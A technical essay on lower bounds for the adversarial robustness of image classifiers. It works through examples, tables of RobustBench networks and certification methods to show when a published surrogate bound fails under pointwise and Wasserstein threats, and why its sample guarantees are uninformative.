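
At a pointwise l∞ budget of 8/255, some networks have a lower bound above their relative accuracy under AutoAttack. These bounds are certainly wrong. Bai and colleagues attribute the errors to the curvature of V(δ), which makes the straight line too low at this budget for most networks.

The graph shows the crossings without naming the networks, but the figures for smaller budgets suggest that Huang2021Exploring may be one of them. At 4/255, its lower bound is 0.869, just below its reference value of 0.878. If doubling the budget again multiplies 1 − Rl by 2.01 to 2.25, as it did between 2/255 and 4/255, the lower bound at 8/255 is between 0.70 and 0.74, which is above the network's accuracy of 0.680 under AutoAttack. The bound would be too high because 1 − Rl would only roughly double between 4/255 and 8/255, while the accuracy lost to attacks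 grows by a factor of about 2.6.

A multi-step attack would largely solve the curvature problem by giving a better estimate of V(δ). But the bound can fail even when V(δ) is known exactly, because its proof depends on an assumption that ordinary networks don't satisfy.

### The separation assumption fails on every test set

An attacker may shift every correct image by δ without changing any label, which violates part (ii) of Assumption 5.1. We can calculate this violation exactly on a finite test set.

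The logits of an ordinary network change continuously with the pixels, so each correctly classified image stays correct if it moves by less than some distance. Let δ be smaller than all of these distances, and also smaller than half the distance between the two most similar images in the set. Suppose an attack changes one colour value of every correct image by δ, up or down, whichever keeps it between 0 and 1. No label changes. The optimal matching pairs each image with its own shifted copy, so the Wasserstein distance between the correct images before and after the attack is δ. The assumption requires this distance divided by δ to approach zero as δ shrinks, but the ratio is 1 for every such δ.

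A theorem's conclusion can be true even if its assumptions are false. On a finite test set under the pointwise threat, this conclusion is trivially true when δ is smaller than the distance from every correctly classified image to its nearest error. No attack then succeeds, so R is 1 and any lower bound of at most 1 is valid. Budgets of practical interest are far larger. At 2/255, 50-step PGD causes new errors on about 3.5% to 8% of the test images, depending on the network.

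### A failure with 100 images

To see what can go wrong at such budgets, suppose a test set has 100 images and the loss is ReDLR. The margin is the negative of ReDLR, so a correctly classified image has a positive margin and becomes an error when its margin reaches zero.

- 30 images are correct with a margin of 0.02.
- 60 images are correct with a margin of 0.80.
- 10 images are misclassified.

Under the pointwise threat, suppose the budget lets the attacker reduce every margin by 0.04. The 30 images with small margins are then misclassified and the other 60 stay correct, so R = 60/90 = 0.667.

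The clean loss is V(0) = −(30 × 0.02 + 60 × 0.80)/100 = −0.486. After the attack, the 30 new errors have a loss of zero and the 60 correct images have a loss of −0.76, so V(δ) = −0.456. The surrogate lower bound is V(δ)/V(0) = 0.938. The straight line slightly overestimates V(δ) as −0.450, which gives 0.926. Either way, the lower bound on accuracy is at least 83%, but the attacker reduces accuracy to 60%.

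The formula assumes that a new error raises the loss by W(0) − C(0), which is 0.54 here, but the 30 new errors each raise it by only 0.02. The average loss rises by 0.03 in total, and dividing that by 0.54 gives new errors on fewer than 6% of the images.

The example also shows that the aims Proposition 5.2 combines in a single attack can conflict. To reach the highest average loss on correct images, −0.507, the attacker must keep the 30 vulnerable images just barely correct, but causing the most errors requires making the classifier get those same images wrong. Combining 60% accuracy with an average of −0.507 would give a V(δ) of −0.304, but no attack can raise the loss above −0.456.

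### When the pointwise bound holds

Whether the pointwise bound holds at a small budget depends on how many images have margins close to zero. Suppose that an attack with budget δ reduces the margin of every correct image by kδ, for some constant k. Let m be the average margin of the correct images, and let h be the share of them per unit of margin near zero. The attacker then turns a share hkδ of the correct images into errors. The straight-line bound with ReDLR allows for a share of kδ/m. The bound therefore holds if

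h ≤ 1/m.

If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and twice their average m, h is 1/(2m), and the bound allows for twice as many errors as the attacker can cause. The bound fails only if margins are concentrated near zero. In the example with 100 images, a third of the correctly classified images have margins below 0.04, so h is about 8.3, while 1/m is 1.85.

Adversarial training pushes images away from errors, so most robust networks plausibly satisfy a condition of this kind. The published results are consistent with this, since the lower bound is below the reference value for all 61 l∞ networks at 2/255 and 4/255, and for all 19 l2 networks at 1/8 and 1/4. Bai and colleagues describe the bound as reliable for small δ, and these results support that for the pointwise threat. A user who wants a rough idea of pointwise robustness in seconds has good reason to compute the bound.

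The record is weaker evidence that the bounds are valid, since the reference value may itself be too high. For Huang2021Exploring at 4/255, the lower bound is 0.009 below the reference, or about 80 of the 10,000 test images. An attack that fooled more than that many additional images, compared with 50-step PGD, would show that this bound is wrong. Such an improvement is plausible. On a ResNet-18 at 8/255, Le and colleagues measured 57.61% accuracy after AutoAttack's PGD component with the DLR loss, 58.39% after the one with cross-entropy, and 55.54% after the full AutoAttack. The improvement should be smaller at 4/255, and the reference already combines both losses. Most of the other bounds are further below the reference, with a median distance of 0.030.

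### Under the W2 threat, errors grow faster than the budget

The W2 bound has a further problem, which gets worse as the budget shrinks. An attacker whose budget is shared across images can use it on those closest to being misclassified, which need to move very little.

Let r be the distance from a correctly classified image to its nearest error. Suppose that for small t, the share of test images with r below t is about gt. The constant g is the density of images at the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. The best attack moves every image with r below some cutoff t and leaves the rest alone. It causes new errors on a share gt of the images. The average of rᵖ over the whole test set is then

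g × t^(p+1) / (p+1),

and the attacker can raise the cutoff until this equals δᵖ. Solving for t and multiplying by g gives

lost accuracy = (p+1)^(1/(p+1)) × (gδ)^(p/(p+1)).

For p = 2, this is 1.44 × (gδ)^(2/3). As p grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the loss approaches gδ, the pointwise result.

We can check the formula against the earlier example in which the nearest errors for 100 images lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and so on. In that example g is 0.01, and the formula predicts losses of 13.9% at a budget of 3 and 64.6% at a budget of 30. Counting the images gives 13% and 64%.

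In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020), Ho-Nguyen and Wright train classifiers to minimise this worst-case probability of misclassification. They express it, as Le and colleagues explain, through the distances to misclassification and a limit on the average cost of moving the images. The calculation above has the same basis. Le and colleagues also cite theoretical work that links the effect of the Wasserstein budget on the error count to the density near the decision boundary.

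The straight-line lower bound allows accuracy to fall in proportion to the budget δ. Halving δ halves the allowed fall but reduces the actual fall by only 37%, so below some budget the actual fall must exceed the allowed one. Suppose g is 3% of the images per 1/255 of distance, and the bound allows accuracy to fall by 20 percentage points at a budget of 1/255.

| W2 budget | Loss the bound allows | Loss the attacker can cause |
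|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 20% | 13.9% |
| 1/510 | 10% | 8.8% |
| 1/1,020 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 1/2,040 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The bound holds at 1/255 and 1/510 and fails at the two smaller budgets. The advice to keep δ small makes sense for the accuracy of V(δ), but here a smaller δ makes the bound less likely to hold.

Unlike the count of errors, the adversarial loss is continuous. Pushing an image across a nearby decision boundary barely changes its loss but adds one error to the count. A shared budget lets the attacker target these images.

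None of this contradicts Theorem 5.1, because a positive density at the boundary violates its assumption. The calculation shows how well separated the classes would have to be. If the share of images within distance t of an error shrinks like t² or faster, the loss under the W2 threat shrinks at least in proportion to δ, and a linear bound is possible. Doubling t should then multiply the share by at least four. For Wang2020Improving, 5.36% of the images become errors within 2/255 and 12.04% within 4/255, a factor of 2.2. The factor is between 2.0 and 2.5 for all 45 l∞ networks in the comparison below, so at these distances the share shrinks far too slowly to meet the condition.

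On a finite test set, the formula eventually stops applying because there are no images between the boundary and the closest one. Wang2020Improving has about 270 test images per 1/255 of distance. If that density continues to the boundary, an attacker with a budget of a thousandth of 1/255 could still cause errors on about a dozen images. The linear bound would become valid again only at budgets too small to matter.

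### A check against the published accuracies

We can check whether the published W2 bounds fail without running a new attack. An attacker with a W2 budget of 1/255 can also use perturbations from a pointwise attack at 2/255 or 4/255, provided that few enough images are perturbed. Bai and colleagues publish the pointwise accuracies but don't make this comparison, so the figures below are new calculations from their results.

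Wang2020Improving has a clean accuracy of 87.51%. Its accuracy falls to 82.15% under the pointwise attack at 2/255 and to 75.47% at 4/255. With distances in units of 1/255, their squares may average at most 1 over the whole test set.

1. The attacker first uses the perturbations that fool the network within 2/255. They affect 5.36% of the images and use at most 0.0536 × 4 = 0.214 of the budget.
2. The remaining 0.786 is available for images that the network mislabels only within 4/255. Each of these uses at most 16, so the attacker can afford another 0.786/16 = 4.91% of the images. There are enough of them, since the pointwise attack fools a further 6.68%.

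Together, these errors reduce accuracy by 10.27 percentage points to 77.2%, so R is at most 0.883. The published lower bound of 0.937 would mean an accuracy of at least 82.0%.

The following table shows every failure among the 45 l∞ networks compared, followed by two networks whose bounds pass.

| Network | New errors within 2/255 | New errors within 4/255 | R is at most | Published lower bound |
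|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang2020Improving | 5.36% | 12.04% | 0.883 | 0.937 |
| Pang2020Boosting | 5.80% | 12.54% | 0.875 | 0.920 |
| Zhang2020Attacks | 6.04% | 13.20% | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Sehwag2021Proxy, ResNeSt-152 | 4.66% | 9.91% | 0.888 | 0.909 |
| Chen2020Adversarial | 6.36% | 14.43% | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Addepalli2021, ResNet-18 | 6.38% | 13.53% | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Wang2023Better, WRN-70-16 | 3.54% | 8.36% | 0.909 | 0.861 |

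At the smaller W2 budget of 1/510, the same five networks fail and the other 40 pass. None of the 19 l2 networks fails at a W2 budget of 1/32 or 1/16. The closest to failing is Augustin2020Adversarial at 1/16, where the attack gives an upper bound of 0.9219 on R and the lower bound is 0.9218.

A comparison with the reference accuracy would reveal none of these failures. For Wang2020Improving, the 50-step W-PGD attack leaves a relative accuracy of 0.955, well above the lower bound. On all 45 networks, the pointwise perturbations cause more errors than W-PGD with the same W2 budget. Le and colleagues found that much of W-PGD's weakness comes from how it divides the budget. This result fits their finding and extends it to a budget eight times smaller.

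### Why five may be too few, or too many

The calculation favors the bounds because it assumes every image needs the full 2/255 or 4/255, even if a smaller perturbation would have been enough. If the distances are instead spread evenly within each range, from 0 to 2/255 and from 2/255 to 4/255, and the density stays the same just beyond 4/255, the attacker could reduce R to about 0.84 on Wang2020Improving, and roughly 40% of the 45 lower bounds would be too high. This is only an estimate, since the published accuracies don't show how the distances are distributed within each range. Running the pointwise attack at 1/255 and 3/255 as well would remove much of the guesswork.

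However, the published W2 results may include only the version of Rl based on the loss after a single step, as the growth of 1 − Rl with the budget suggested. The straight-line version could be lower, and some of the failures might then disappear.

We can estimate the slope at zero by fitting a parabola to the loss allowed at 1/510 and 1/255. For Wang2020Improving, this gives a straight-line bound of about 0.905, which is still above the attack's upper limit of 0.883. Pang2020Boosting and Zhang2020Attacks would also fail narrowly, with bounds of about 0.88. The ResNeSt-152 and Chen2020Adversarial would pass, with bounds of about 0.87 and 0.83. If the distances are spread evenly, however, all five fail even with the straight-line bound.

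So the published values for five networks are not valid lower bounds, but the number of failures under the exact definition is less certain. Wang2020Improving is the strongest case, because its bound fails by the largest amount and seems to fail under either version.

### Narrow gaps and failures coincide

The five failing networks have the five narrowest gaps of the 45, with widths from 0.053 to 0.084. Huang2022Revisiting_WRN-A4 has the next narrowest, at 0.095. Its bound of 0.888 passes by a margin of 0.009, since the attack shows only that R is at most 0.897.

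This is because the true loss of accuracy varies less between networks than the loss the lower bound allows for. With a W2 budget of 1/255, the pointwise perturbations remove 9% to 15% of clean accuracy on the 45 networks, while the lower bounds allow for losses of 6% to 24%. The one-step upper bound is close to 1 on every network, so a narrow gap between the bounds means that the lower bound allows for little loss. On the five networks where the lower bound fails, it allows for less loss than the attacker can cause.

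For the W2 threat, a narrow gap is therefore not a sign of precision. In the earlier comparison of architectures, the ResNeSt-152 had a much narrower gap than an 18-layer network trained with the same recipe, but its published lower bound is one of the five that fail, while the 18-layer network's passes. At least part of the difference in gap comes from a lower bound that is too high.

There is no comparable evidence against narrow gaps under the pointwise threat. Huang2021Exploring has one of the narrowest gaps at 4/255, and its lower bound is still below the reference. However, its extrapolated bound at 8/255 is well above AutoAttack's figure, so a tight bound at one budget does not guarantee a valid bound at a larger one.

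### More attack steps can make the W2 bound worse

The multi-step bound that Bai and colleagues suggest helps if the one-step bound is too high because the estimate of V(δ) was too low, but it cannot help if the cause is that new errors raise the loss by less than W(0) − C(0).

Extra steps can also raise the W2 lower bound towards the W-PGD reference, which is risky when the reference is too high. For the Addepalli2021 ResNet-18 at 1/255, the bound is 0.763 and the reference is 0.953, but the pointwise perturbations show that the true value is at most 0.862. If extra steps raised the bound more than about halfway to the reference, it would exceed the true value and become invalid, even though it would look tighter on the graph.

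## What would a guaranteed lower bound require?

A guaranteed lower bound on adversarial accuracy requires a minimum increase in loss for each new error, whereas the surrogate bound uses an average. It also requires an upper bound on V(δ) that holds for every attack. The minimum increase follows from the ranges of the losses. The upper bound is much harder to find, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss.

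### Two inequalities that hold at every budget

Every error has a cross-entropy (CE) of at least log 2, and CE is never negative. After any permitted attack, the average CE is therefore at least log 2 times the share of errors. That average can't exceed V(δ), so the share of errors is at most V(δ)/log 2, and

Aδ ≥ 1 − V(δ)/log 2.

This bound holds for any network, any set of images and any budget, but it is loose. In the earlier example with 90% clean accuracy and V(δ) = 0.55, it gives 1 − 0.55/0.693 = 0.21, while the surrogate bound gives 0.80. Even with no attacker, when V(0) = 0.40, it is only 0.42. Part of the looseness comes from images the network already gets wrong. Their average CE is 1.75, so each counts as about two and a half errors on average. Replacing CE with the smaller of CE and log 2 avoids this and raises the bound with no attacker to at least 0.58.

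ReDLR lies between −1 and 0 and equals 0 on every error. After any attack, the average of −ReDLR is therefore at most the share of correct images. It is also at least −V(δ), so

Aδ ≥ −V(δ).

In the earlier ReDLR example, V(δ) is −0.48. The inequality guarantees 48% accuracy, compared with 80% from the surrogate bound.

### Where the surrogate bound gets its extra tightness

Let m be the average margin (−ReDLR) of the correct images before the attack. Errors contribute nothing to the average loss, so V(0) = −Am. Multiplying the surrogate bound R ≥ V(δ)/V(0) by A then gives

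Aδ ≥ −V(δ)/m.

This is the ReDLR inequality divided by m. Since m is at most 1, the division raises the bound. In the example, the bound rises from 0.48 to 0.48/0.60 = 0.80.

Dividing by the average margin of the images that are still correct after the worst attack would be valid. The surrogate bound instead divides by the average margin before the attack, which is often smaller because the attacker turns images with small margins into errors. In the example with 100 images, the average margin is 0.54 before the attack and 0.76 among the images still correct after it, and V(δ) is −0.456. Dividing its magnitude by 0.76 gives the true accuracy of 60%, but dividing by 0.54 overstates it as 84%.

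The clean margins of the individual images give a better guaranteed bound. An attacker who only wants errors has no reason to move an image that will stay correct, so we can assume that the survivors keep their clean margins. Across N images, these margins must add up to at least −V(δ) × N. To find the fewest possible survivors, we add up the clean margins, largest first, until the sum reaches that value. In the example, the sum must reach 45.6 and the largest margins are 0.80, so at least 57 images survive. The surrogate bound goes wrong because margins differ, and this calculation would reproduce it exactly if all correct images had the same margin.

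CE allows a similar calculation. A new error raises the loss on an image by at least log 2 minus its clean CE. If every correct image in the CE example has a clean CE of 0.25, each new error raises the loss by at least 0.443, whereas the surrogate bound assumes 1.5. A rise of 0.15 in mean CE can then produce new errors on at most 34% of the images.

| Lower bound on accuracy | CE example | 100 images, ReDLR |
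|---|---|---|
| Inequality alone | 21% | 46% |
| Inequality with the clean loss of each image | 56% | 57% |
| Surrogate bound | 80% | 84% |

Using individual margins also avoids the failure at small W2 budgets. If margins are spread evenly near zero, a small rise in V(δ) allows a share of errors proportional to the square root of that rise. If the ceiling on the rise is also proportional to the budget, halving the budget reduces the allowed loss of accuracy by 29%, while the loss the attacker can cause falls by 37%. The allowed loss therefore stays above the loss the attacker can cause as the budget shrinks.

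Every guaranteed figure in the table depends on knowing V(δ) or an upper bound on it. If an attack reaches an average ReDLR of −0.48 but a stronger attack could reach −0.40, an evaluator who relies on the first attack will claim a lower bound of 48% on adversarial accuracy when the inequality supports only 40%.

### Lipschitz constants

The simplest ceiling is V(0) + Lδ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. It has to be fairly tight to be useful. In the CE example, the plain inequality gives no positive lower bound on accuracy once the ceiling reaches log 2, so Lδ must stay below 0.293. The loss actually rises by 0.15, so L can be at most about twice the average slope over that budget.

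Le and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of how loose a global Lipschitz constant can be. The loss has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope 1/2 beyond that, and the only data point is at 2. The constant is 1, but an attacker with a W1 budget of δ can raise the loss by only δ/2.

For ReLU networks, the first version of their paper (October 2025) gives an explicit constant. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the network is linear apart from a fixed offset, and one matrix describes how the logits respond to the pixels. With an l2 budget,

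L = √2 × the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a perturbation.

The √2 is the maximum length of the gradient of CE with respect to the logits. The theorem is for the W1 threat, but its ceiling also holds for attackers with a W2 or pointwise budget of δ, because they also satisfy the W1 limit. The constant is hard to compute because the number of matrices can double with every unit. Multiplying separate limits for the layers is much quicker but gives a larger constant.

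Le and colleagues state the theorem for both CE and DLR, but it can't be correct for DLR. Multiplying all logits by 0.001 makes L a thousand times smaller but leaves DLR unchanged on every image. Repeating this scaling would push the ceiling down to V(0), which would mean that no attack could raise the loss. The theorem therefore can't provide the ceiling that the ReDLR inequality needs.

Estimating L from sampled gradients does not give a guaranteed bound, as the CLEVER score shows. The score is the network's margin for the correct class divided by an estimate of the steepest slope near the image, and it is meant to be a distance within which no attack can succeed. Siedel and colleagues compared these distances with successful attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images in the l2 norm. With 5 batches of 5 samples, an attack succeeded within the estimated distance on 37% of the images for an ordinarily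 trained network. With 500 batches of 1,024 samples, this still happened on 15%, and the computation took 18.5 hours. For an adversarially trained network, the figure was 14%.

### Following the perturbation through the layers

A verifier can get a tighter ceiling on the loss by considering only the images within the budget and tracking what each layer can produce from them. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) describes how Wong and Kolter (2018) replaced each ReLU with linear constraints and computed a region that contains every set of logits the attacker can reach. The highest loss in that region is therefore a ceiling, though it may exceed the true maximum because the region may also contain logits that no permitted image produces.

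To see what the constraints achieve, suppose the attacker can choose any x between −1 and 1, and the network computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). A wrong logit minus the correct one equals h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.6, so the network is right as long as this difference is negative.

- The true maximum is −0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network is always right.
- Treating the units separately, h₁ can be as high as 1 and h₂ as low as 0, which gives a ceiling of 0.4. No single x produces both values.
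- With linear constraints, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. The ceiling falls to 0.15, which is still too high to prove anything.
- Considering x below 0 and above 0 separately makes h₁ exactly linear in each case. The ceilings are −0.6 and −0.1, which proves that the network is right.

Bound-propagation verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine linear constraints with this kind of splitting. Each split tightens the upper bound but takes more computation. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that the looseness also builds up from layer to layer, because each layer's constraints depend on the ranges computed for earlier layers.

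Bertsimas and colleagues prove a lemma that turns such ceilings into an upper bound on the loss. If the difference between each wrong class's logit and the correct one is set to the highest value it can reach within the budget, the resulting loss is at least as high as the loss on any permitted image. For example, suppose there are two wrong classes, whose logits can get no closer than 0.5 and 1 below the correct one. CE is then at most log(1 + e^(−0.5) + e⁻¹) = 0.680. The true maximum may be lower, because the two differences may need different perturbations to reach their highest values.

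The lemma requires a loss that never falls when the gap between the correct class's logit and a lower wrong-class logit shrinks. CE meets this requirement, but DLR and ReDLR don't, because on a correctly classified image both fall when the third-largest logit rises.

### An approximate ceiling and a proven one

Bertsimas and colleagues use the lemma in two training methods. The approximate method uses a linear estimate of the maximum logit difference for each wrong class, equal to the current difference plus the budget times the dual norm of its gradient. The estimate is exact as long as no ReLU unit switches on or off within the budget. If units do switch, the difference can rise faster than the linear estimate, so the estimate may not be an upper bound.

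Approximating the logits linearly is still better than approximating the loss linearly, as Bai and colleagues do. Consider a linear network with two classes, where the correct logit leads by 3 and the attacker can reduce the lead to 2. The cross-entropy rises from 0.049 to 0.127. A linear approximation of the cross-entropy predicts only 0.096, whereas a linear approximation of the logits gives exactly the true value.

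Bertsimas and colleagues compared the approximate upper bound on the loss with the loss that PGD attacks reached, for networks they trained on 46 UCI data sets. With l∞ budgets from 0.0008 to 0.01, the bound was above the attack's loss in 99% of the comparisons. The share fell to 95% at a budget of 0.1 and 79% at 1.0. PGD may miss the highest loss, so the approximate bound may fall below the true maximum more often than it fell below the attack's loss.

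Their other method gives a proven upper bound, but only for the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. They split each layer into a convex and a concave part, which reduces the problem to perturbations that move a single pixel value up or down by the full amount allowed. There are only 6,144 of these for a CIFAR-10 image. The result is little help against l∞ attacks, because a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an l1 norm of about 96.

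### Certifying images one at a time

Under the pointwise threat, a verifier that has a CE ceiling for each image can count the images whose ceiling is below log 2 (about 0.693) instead of averaging the ceilings. Suppose the ceilings for three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 0.733, which is above log 2, so the CE inequality gives no useful bound. But the first two ceilings are below log 2, so the network is guaranteed to classify those images correctly, and adversarial accuracy is at least 2/3.

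Counting gives a lower bound at least as high as averaging does. An image with ceiling U contributes 1 − U/log 2 to the average. If U is below log 2, this contribution is at most 1, and the image counts as 1. Otherwise the contribution is zero or less, and the image counts as 0. The same argument applies to ReDLR, where the verifier counts the images with a negative ceiling.

The verifier can do better still by checking the logits instead of the loss. If the logits of all nine wrong classes on a CIFAR-10 image stay at least 0.1 below that of the correct class, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. The CE ceiling from the lemma could still be as high as log(1 + 9e^(−0.1)) = 2.21, more than three times log 2.

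The *certified accuracy* is the share of images with a certificate. If a verifier certifies 45% of the images and an attack leaves 60% correct, adversarial accuracy is between 45% and 60%. With more computation, some of the remaining 15% can be certified or successfully attacked. The surrogate gap doesn't divide images into certified, successfully attacked and undecided, and it is narrow partly because it relies on an unproven assumption about the loss from an error.

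Certified accuracy is often much lower than accuracy under attack, especially for large networks trained only to withstand attacks. Training a network to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss can make certification easier, but it usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracies have been far below the 73.71% that RobustBench's leading network achieves under AutoAttack.

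Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the layers by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to an image many times and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the network chooses one class at least 90% of the time, no perturbation with an l2 norm below 0.32 can change the smoothed answer. Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved this kind of guarantee. The evaluator has to estimate the 90% from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier and gives no lower bound on the adversarial accuracy of the original network.

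### When images share a budget

Under a distributional threat, the attacker may move some images much further than δ, so certificates at distance δ are not enough. One solution is to charge the attacker for distance. For p = 2 and any price γ ≥ 0,

V(δ) ≤ γδ² + average over images of max [J(x′) − γ × (distance from x to x′)²].

The inequality holds because the attacker's squared distances average at most δ², so the penalty averages at most γδ². The maximum is hard to find in general, but if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs the loss's, and the expression in brackets has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) based their certificates on this. Their method excludes ordinary ReLU networks, which are not smooth, and a large γ makes the upper bound loose unless δ is small.

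*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives an upper bound on V(δ) − V(0) that doesn't require the loss to be smooth or even Lipschitz. For each distance t, the method takes the largest rise in loss that moving any single test image by up to t can cause. For p = 2, it plots this rise against t² and draws the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the plot. The bound is the curve's height at δ². It holds because dividing the budget among images amounts to averaging points on the plot, and such an average can't lie above the concave curve.

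The most vulnerable image determines the curve, which is a weakness. Suppose the loss counts errors, and the closest error to any correctly classified image is at a distance of 0.1. The curve then rises linearly from 0 to 1 as t² rises from 0 to 0.01. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling allows new errors on 25% of the images, even if every other image is a hundred times further from an error.

Finding the largest rise at each distance is also as hard as finding the adversarial loss. Chu therefore proposes a looser score that one can compute layer by layer. Chu reports that this score is tighter than Lipschitz and gradient-based certificates in a regression experiment, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

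If a verifier can prove a safe distance for each image, it can bound accuracy under the W2 threat without using a loss. The calculation is the same knapsack problem as before, with safe distances replacing the unknown distances to the nearest errors. Suppose a network classifies all ten test images correctly, with safe distances of 0.2 for two of them, 0.4 for three and 0.8 for five. A W2 budget of 0.25 allows the squared distances to add up to 10 × 0.25² = 0.625. Changing the predictions for the first five images takes at least 0.56, and the remaining 0.065 covers at most about a tenth of another image. Accuracy is therefore at least about 49%.

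Even certificates at a single distance are useful. If a verifier certifies a share c of the images at distance ε, the attacker can move at most a share (δ/ε)² of the test set that far, so

Aδ ≥ c − (δ/ε)².

With 60% of the images certified at an l∞ distance of 2/255, accuracy is at least 54% for a W2 budget of 1/510 and at least 35% for a budget of 1/255.

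## Do bounds computed on a test set hold for new images?

All the bounds so far, including the guaranteed ones, apply to a fixed set of test images, usually the 10,000 in CIFAR-10. A user also wants to know how the network will perform on untested images. Estimating this requires knowing what an attacker can do to the test images and how well those images represent others. Better attacks and proofs reduce the uncertainty about what an attacker can do, but they don't reduce sampling error, the difference between a sample and the source it came from.

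Sampling error is small and easy to calculate when the attacker perturbs each image separately. When the images share a single perturbation budget, Bai and colleagues derive guarantees from the distance between the sample and the distribution it was drawn from, but for images of realistic size these guarantees are too loose to be informative.

### Attacks and certificates that treat images separately

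Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 test images independently from the same source as future images, and runs a fixed pointwise attack on a network developed without those images. Whether the attack succeeds on one image doesn't depend on the others, so the number of images that stay correct behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a biased coin. If the accuracy under attack is a, its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/10,000). At 80% accuracy, this is 0.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 points. The interval is ±2.5 points with 1,000 images and ±7.8 points with 100, the batch size in the timing experiments.

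The same formula applies to certified accuracy. In the earlier example, 45% of the images were certified and 60% were still correct after an attack. With 10,000 images, each figure has a margin of about one point, so adversarial accuracy on new images is between about 44% and 61%. Testing more images would hardly narrow this range, because most of its width comes from the 15% of images that were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

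Sampling error matters more when two networks are close. The two WideResNet-70-16 networks with pointwise accuracies of 66.11% and 66.58% differ by only 0.47 points, or 47 images. If the attack succeeds against only one of the two networks on 10% of the images, the margin on the difference is about ±0.6 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. Comparing many networks widens the margins further. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any accuracy, gives a margin of 1.4 points for one network, but 2.0 points for each network if all the margins must hold for 60 networks at once.

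The surrogate lower bound also has sampling error, because its formula contains averages. W(0) is the least certain of these because it is computed only from the misclassified images. In the earlier example with 90% clean accuracy, these are 1,000 of 10,000 images. If their cross-entropies have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on W(0) is about ±0.06, which moves the bound of 0.889 by about 0.005 either way. With ReDLR, W(0) is always zero, so the error from W(0) disappears.

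None of these margins covers images from a different source, such as another camera. Bai and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Why a shared budget changes the calculation

Under the W2 threat, whether the attacker can cause an error on one image depends on the rest of the test set. Suppose the set has two images and the budget is 0.5, so the squared distances can total at most 0.5. The first image lies 0.6 from its nearest error. If the second lies 0.3 from an error, the attacker can cause both errors, because 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. If the second lies 0.5 from an error, causing that error uses 0.25, and the remaining 0.25 is only about 70% of the 0.36 that the first image requires. The outcomes are no longer independent, so the coin-toss formula doesn't apply.

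With W-PGD, the results for different images depend on each other even more, because the step lengths and the projection are both computed from the whole set. An evaluator could roughly estimate the variation by running the attack separately on ten groups of 1,000 images.

### Treating new images as an attack

Bai and colleagues address this problem using the Wasserstein distance. Let P be the distribution of all images and P̂ a sample from it. If P̂ is within Wasserstein distance ε of P, then P is one of the distributions that an attacker with budget ε could produce from P̂. A limit on the damage such an attacker can do therefore also limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on the sample.

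Corollary 5.3 applies this to clean accuracy. If the N training images and the M test images both lie within ε of the source, they lie within 2ε of each other, and

test accuracy ≥ training accuracy × Rl + o(ε),

where Rl is the surrogate lower bound on the training images at a budget of 2ε. With 99% training accuracy and an Rl of 0.9, test accuracy would be at least about 89%, apart from the unknown o(ε). The corollary holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2K exp(−Kεⁿ × min(M, N)), where n is the number of pixel values and K is a constant that depends on n and p.

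Corollary 5.5 is about adversarial accuracy on new images. With hats marking values from the training set, it gives

A − Aδ ≤ (V̂(δ) − V̂(0)) / (Ŵ(0) − Ĉ(0)) + 2Lδ / (Ŵ(0) − Ĉ(0)) + o(δ)

with a probability of at least 1 − K exp(−KNδⁿ). The fraction with V̂ is the surrogate limit on lost accuracy, and the fraction with 2Lδ is the allowance for moving to new images. If the sample lies within δ of its source, V(δ) and V(0) can each differ from their training values by up to Lδ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

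No attack can raise the average loss by more than Lδ, so this allowance is at least twice the surrogate limit. In the example where the surrogate limit on lost accuracy is 10%, the limit from Corollary 5.5 is at least 30%, and much more if L is a loose constant. More training images make the corollary more likely to hold, but they don't reduce the allowance, because Bai and colleagues set ε equal to δ in the proof.

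Both corollaries rely on the separation assumption behind Rl, which ordinary networks violate. The step from the sample to its source also has a gap, because the distance d is infinite between images with different labels. The Wasserstein distance between sample and source is therefore finite only if each class has exactly the same share in both. If ten classes are equally common, the chance that 10,000 random images include exactly 1,000 of each is about 3 in 10^17. Drawing a fixed number of images from each class would solve this, but the sample size in the formulas would then be the number of images per class.

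### What 3,072 dimensions do to the guarantee

The probabilities in both corollaries come from Fournier and Guillin (2015), who studied how quickly a sample approaches the distribution it is drawn from as it grows. In the form that Bai and colleagues use, the expected distance between the two is at most K × N^(−1/n). Chu notes that this rate applies when n is more than twice p, so it covers the W2 threat on images but not the pointwise one.

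For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, so N^(−1/n) is 0.997 with 10,000 images and 0.996 with all 50,000 training images. Halving either value would take 2^3,072 (about 10^925) times as many images.

The probabilities are no better. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, δⁿ is about 10^−4,619, and at an l2 budget of 1/2 it is about 10^−925. Either value multiplied by 50,000 is still practically zero, so the exponential is practically 1 and the guaranteed probability is about 1 − K. K must be at least 1, because the inequality also has to hold for arbitrarily small distances, which any sample almost certainly exceeds. The guaranteed probability is therefore about zero or lower, which makes the corollaries uninformative.

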